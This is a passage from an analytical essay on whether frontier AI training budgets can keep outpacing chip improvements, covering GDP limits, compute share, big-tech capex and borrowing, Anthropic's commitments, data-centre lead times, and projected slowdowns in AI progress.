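Some tasks are beyond every model except the newest. These tasks don't appear in the 13-fold figure until a model reaches the required score, and buyers have no cheaper alternative until a second model does. Judging by the open-weight models, the wait for a second model is often a year or less. Heavy spending therefore seems to buy a temporary lead, which the developer has to keep spending to renew. A follower that waits a year can train to the same level for about $22 million instead of $100 million, if it is large enough to benefit fully from the better methods.

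## How long can spending keep outrunning the hardware?

Developers can probably keep raising their budgets much faster than chips improve for a few more years, but not far past 2030 unless AI makes the whole economy grow faster. Funding is still available, although the largest technology companies now spend more on data centres and equipment than their operations bring in. If budgets stopped growing, progress might slow to about half its present pace, or to a fifth if research into better methods slowed along with growth in compute.

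### Why budgets have a ceiling

A budget can't outgrow the economy that pays for it for long. If the cost of the most expensive run grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches a given limit after

T = ln(limit / present cost) / ln g

years. Grok 4's training run cost about $490 million in July 2025, and US GDP is about $33 trillion. At 3.5-fold growth a year, a single run would cost 1% of GDP by late 2030 and all of it by mid-2034. At 2.4-fold growth, it would cost all of GDP by early 2038.

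In a similar calculation in 2023, Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, warned that the hardware for one frontier model could in theory cost more than US GDP around the mid-2030s, according to Meyer. Three years later, the faster trend still gives about the same date. Heim argued that the trend has to end before then, because few people would pay even 1% of GDP for a training run unless the capabilities were "quite good".

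Chip improvements face physical limits, but as long as price-performance improves, a constant budget buys more compute every year. The chip industry has to raise its research spending to keep improving chips, but far more slowly than the cost of frontier training is rising. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7% a year. At 3.5-fold growth a year, the cost of frontier training rises 18-fold in 28 months.

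### How earlier predictions of the end turned out

In January 2022 Lohn and Musser expected the growth in training compute to break from its trend within two to three years, if it had not done so already. They projected that if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, as it had on the old trend, the largest training run would cost as much as the $3.5 billion National Ignition Facility by October 2022 and more than a year of the Apollo programme by October 2024. At 2.2% of GDP, a year of Apollo would have cost about $450 billion.

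That trend had already slowed around 2018, and the costliest known run still cost only about a seventh as much as the National Ignition Facility. But the slower trend that replaced it has continued well past their deadline. Total spending on computing has also become very large. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan $720–740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is about 2.2% of US GDP, the same share as Apollo, though some of the money pays for things other than AI.

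Other forecasters underestimated total spending. Bruegel (2024), a European think tank, wrote that the world's AI hardware could cost more than $1 trillion by the mid-2030s, but yearly AI capex is already approaching that level. Even forecasts for the current year have been too low. Wall Street's consensus for AI capex in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

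Forecasts of spending on single training runs have often been too high, while forecasts of the whole industry's spending have been too low. Most of the industry's computing goes to experiments, customers and other kinds of AI, so a forecast of one can't be used as a forecast of the other.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

A developer can increase its compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much of the supply is left to take. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic probably had more than 1 million, out of roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. Together they had perhaps 15–20% of the total.

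OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. If two companies start with 20% and keep growing at these rates, their share after t years is

20% × (4/3)^t

The two companies' share of the world's AI computing power would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five. It could reach 80% sooner, because the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the world's stock grew at that rate and the two companies' stock still grew fourfold a year, their share would reach 80% in three years.

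In practice they could not get that much, because other companies want chips too. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and use much of it for cloud customers, advertising and recommendations. The five best-equipped frontier developers, including those two companies' AI labs, probably used a little under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so their combined share can only about double. Competition also raises prices, so part of the extra spending buys no extra compute. The price of renting chips rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI suggests that the most likely reason is demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

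Once developers can't increase their share, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Fourfold growth would then require capex to more than double every year. If price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year, steady fourfold growth in compute requires spending to grow by

4 / 1.49 ≈ 2.7-fold a year.

Capex would rise from about $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of current US GDP. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

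The estimates of each company's share are tentative, especially for Anthropic, Google and Meta. But if the starting share is off by a factor of two, the end of this extra growth shifts by only two and a half years at the first set of rates and a year and a half at the second.

### Spending more than comes in

Until recently the large technology companies paid for data centres mostly out of the cash their businesses produced. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared capital expenditure (capex) with operating cash flow at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Since early 2023 capex had grown about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. On those trends, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

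Capex may have overtaken operating cash flow slightly earlier, as Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the crossing to the second quarter. In the third quarter, free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) was minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion at Meta, according to a Chinese review of the results (王, 2026). Microsoft had a surplus of $18.6 billion, so the four companies together were $26 billion short. AI was not the only cause, since Alphabet also paid a European Union fine of $5.2 billion and built up stocks of chips to sell.

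These companies can still make a profit when their cash flow is negative, because they pay for a data centre at once but count the cost against profit gradually, over the years they use it. They can cover the cash shortfall by borrowing, selling shares or using savings. Five of them issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

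The four largest spenders show little sign of slowing down. Their capex passed $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* reports that Amazon's chief executive expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than the $220 billion planned for 2026. Microsoft cut its plan for the year by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Bank of America estimates that the large cloud companies' capex could reach $1.163 trillion in 2027, leaving them with a cash shortfall of about $163 billion.

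Investors may object to the spending before lenders do. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% after its third-quarter results, their worst day ever, partly because of disappointing advertising sales, although its cloud revenue had doubled in a year. 王 reports that S&P Global, a credit-rating agency, expects negative cash flow at six large companies in 2026 and 2027 and a recovery only by 2029. If capital spending kept growing 70% a year, the four largest spenders would need about $6 trillion in 2030, or 18% of present US GDP.

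### Can revenue catch up?

The main reason to expect budgets to keep rising is that customers are paying much more for AI. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, after tripling in 2024 and more than quadrupling in 2025 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). The total slightly overstates what the two companies receive, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

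You and Bye trace much of the recent growth to coding agents, which became far more useful in late 2025. Revenue could level off once most programmers have adopted them, or new abilities could bring in new groups of customers. Like spending, revenue is limited by the size of the world economy. If it kept tripling every year, it would equal the present world economy in about six years.

Running the models has become more profitable as well. According to *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), OpenAI earned about $6 billion from August to December 2025, while GPT-5 was its leading model, and spent about $4 billion on computing to serve users. The remaining $2 billion did not cover the $5 billion it had spent on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after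 the cost of serving paying customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier, by Tom's Hardware's calculation. Including the cost of free access, it kept about 81 cents, but research spending still left it with an operating loss.

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it does now. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts its obligations to buy and lease capacity, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion through 2045. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. Anthropic may not be able to cut these costs if sales disappoint. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites an earlier Reuters report that the company would have to pay about 80% of a smaller, $518 billion total whether or not it used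 the capacity. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that its customers can leave at any time.

Even these commitments don't secure enough capacity to continue the present trend. If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, as Epoch AI finds it has so far, the company would spend about $100 billion over the next twelve months and $400 billion in the twelve after that. Its contracts require about $452 billion in total by the end of 2030, or an average of about $117 billion a year after the first twelve months. This is a minimum, since Anthropic can sign more contracts.

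### Borrowing against future revenue

A developer can start building before it has the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, using Anthropic as a case study. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of loans connected with it, many of them arranged before Anthropic's revenue surged.

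In the largest deal, a company created for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the loans, and if they stop, the lenders can sell the chips to recover money. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promises to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt. The largest part of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. Part of the reason for the higher rate is that the unprotected lenders are also repaid last.

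The data centres are financed in a similar way. Project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build five sites, and Google promises to cover some of the losses if the firm renting them stops paying. Broadcom and its financial partners plan to use the same method for more than 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2028. The chips alone would cost about $700 billion at roughly the first deal's price per gigawatt.

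Epoch AI's case is convincing for the next year or two, since lenders have already committed the money. It is weaker for larger sums, because many of the deals depend on promises from the same few suppliers. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ* reports that Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD are also supporting Meta's plan to issue $95 billion of securities. Even Google's parent had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If AI revenue disappointed, borrowers might miss payments just as their backers' own sales fell.

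The Information describes capital, rather than compute, as already the main bottleneck. It combines Nvidia's estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt with a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of demand by 2030 to estimate a total investment of around $7 trillion. Lending $50 billion to one fast-growing company doesn't show that lenders could supply a hundred times as much.

### Larger projects take longer

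Larger investments also take longer to have an effect. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long developers wait for compute at different levels of investment.

| What the developer needs | Investment | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
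| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time a project takes. Longer waits also slow investment decisions, because investors want to see what one project earns before they pay for a much larger one. With this delay, OpenAI's stock of compute would be worth a trillion dollars around 2035 instead of around 2030. Epoch AI thought the added wait might be only half as long, and some companies have built much faster. xAI, for example, finished its first large data centre in 122 days.

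The delay has not yet stopped total spending from accelerating, but it helps explain why Microsoft could not spend everything it had planned. At this scale, AI developers have to wait for factories and equipment that take years to build. The same kind of wait kept chip buyers from speeding up Moore's law.

Electricity could become a limit at about the same time as money. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that data centres across the United States, working together, could have enough power by 2030 for a training run of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP. If the largest run grew fivefold each year from Grok 4, it would reach about 7 × 10^29 FLOP by the start of 2030, towards the upper end of that range.

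### How much would progress slow?

Training compute grows about fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Multiplying the two gives the growth in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better methods:

5 × 3 = 15-fold a year

If spending stayed flat, chips would still improve by about 1.35-fold a year and methods by threefold:

1.35 × 3 ≈ 4-fold a year

Model performance tends to improve by similar steps each time compute multiplies by the same factor, so growth factors should be compared by their logarithms. The ratio ln 4 / ln 15 is 0.51, so progress would continue at about half its present pace. With the higher estimate of 1.49-fold for chips, it would continue at 55% of that pace.

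Growth in physical compute alone would slow far more. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems will have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, assuming developers build systems costing $140 billion in 2028. Continuing that trend to 2030 would require $770 billion, which Nesov thinks is out of reach unless AI has become far more useful by then. With flat funding and chips improving 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

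The estimate of half the pace assumes that researchers keep finding better methods at the same rate, but they find them by running experiments, which need compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this dependence on compute in a model of AI progress. It measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. The evaluation organisation METR found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

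In the model, time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods. Efficiency improves through experiments, but each improvement may make the next one harder to find. After a period of steady growth, the model gives

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute

where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experimental compute grow together, both sources of progress are proportional to the growth in compute. Because time horizon and compute have both grown at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues infer that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizon.

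The next table applies both assumptions to different rates of spending, with chips improving 1.35-fold a year. The last two columns give the resulting pace of progress as a share of today's.

| Yearly growth in spending | Growth in compute | Pace if methods keep improving threefold | Pace if methods slow with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3.5-fold (frontier training now) | 5-fold | 100% | 100% |
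| 1.7-fold (recent capex trend) | 2.3-fold | 71% | 52% |
| 1.23-fold (recent cash-flow trend) | 1.7-fold | 59% | 32% |
| None | 1.35-fold | 52% | 19% |

The true figures probably lie between those in the last two columns, because researchers also improve methods by thinking, and a developer short of chips can choose its experiments more carefully. When Whitfill and colleagues added the number of researchers to their model, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. That result assumes developers keep hiring as fast as before, which they might not do on a flat budget.

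One test of part of the model compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use nearly the same methods. Time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, as predicted, and one shared slope explained 91% of the variation within each group of results. The line flattened somewhat for the largest language models, and most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, so the test supports the model but is not conclusive.

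### What a slowdown would do to capability forecasts

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, which the press reported in September 2025. Under these projections, compute grows at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In the paper's forecast, this slowdown delays agents that can complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins.

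Diminishing returns would make the delays longer. When the researchers fitted a curve that flattens as compute grows, the projected delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. Extending the seven-month doubling time could therefore give roughly correct forecasts for the next few years but badly wrong ones for the 2030s.

These dates depend heavily on the spending projections, which predate the 2026 surge in revenue. If higher revenue lets OpenAI spend more than it projected, the slowdown will come later. The calculation also assumes that compute, not labour, limits research. That assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without more chips.

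*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study of time horizons, expects limits on compute to slow the trend only somewhat, because developers would invest more in better methods. It also expects AI to automate much of AI research once agents can complete tasks that take people tens of hours, which would speed up progress. Developers already use agents heavily. According to Epoch AI, spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month, although this doesn't show how much faster their research goes.

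### Why the slowdown might come late

AI compute would keep growing quickly for a few years after spending stopped growing, because new chips add to those already in use. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute triples in one year, as it did in 2025, and capex then stays flat while price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year. If no chips wear out, the stock doubles the next year, then grows 1.7-fold and 1.6-fold in the two after that, gradually approaching the rate of chip improvement. Developers could also move compute from experiments to final training runs. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two after growth in total compute slowed.

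Chips would also get cheaper if weak demand forced Nvidia and other suppliers to accept lower profits, but the gain would come only once. One estimate, from a discussion of Nesov's post, was that removing all avoidable profit would cut the cost of a training system by at most 60%, equivalent to less than three years of ordinary improvement. Chip makers would also have less money for research, which might slow further improvements in price-performance.

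Spending might fall instead of levelling off. A developer with large fixed commitments and shrinking revenue would have to cut its research, and lenders would be less willing to finance the next data centre. But if AI raised economic growth substantially, the economy could support larger budgets.

Progress would probably slow some time after spending did. Developers need time to learn how to use a larger supply of compute, and they can keep finding improvements with the chips they have. Another reader of Nesov's post guessed that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not look much slower until 2031 or 2032. If that is right, forecasters could see signs of the slowdown in company accounts and chip sales two or three years before it appeared in benchmark scores.
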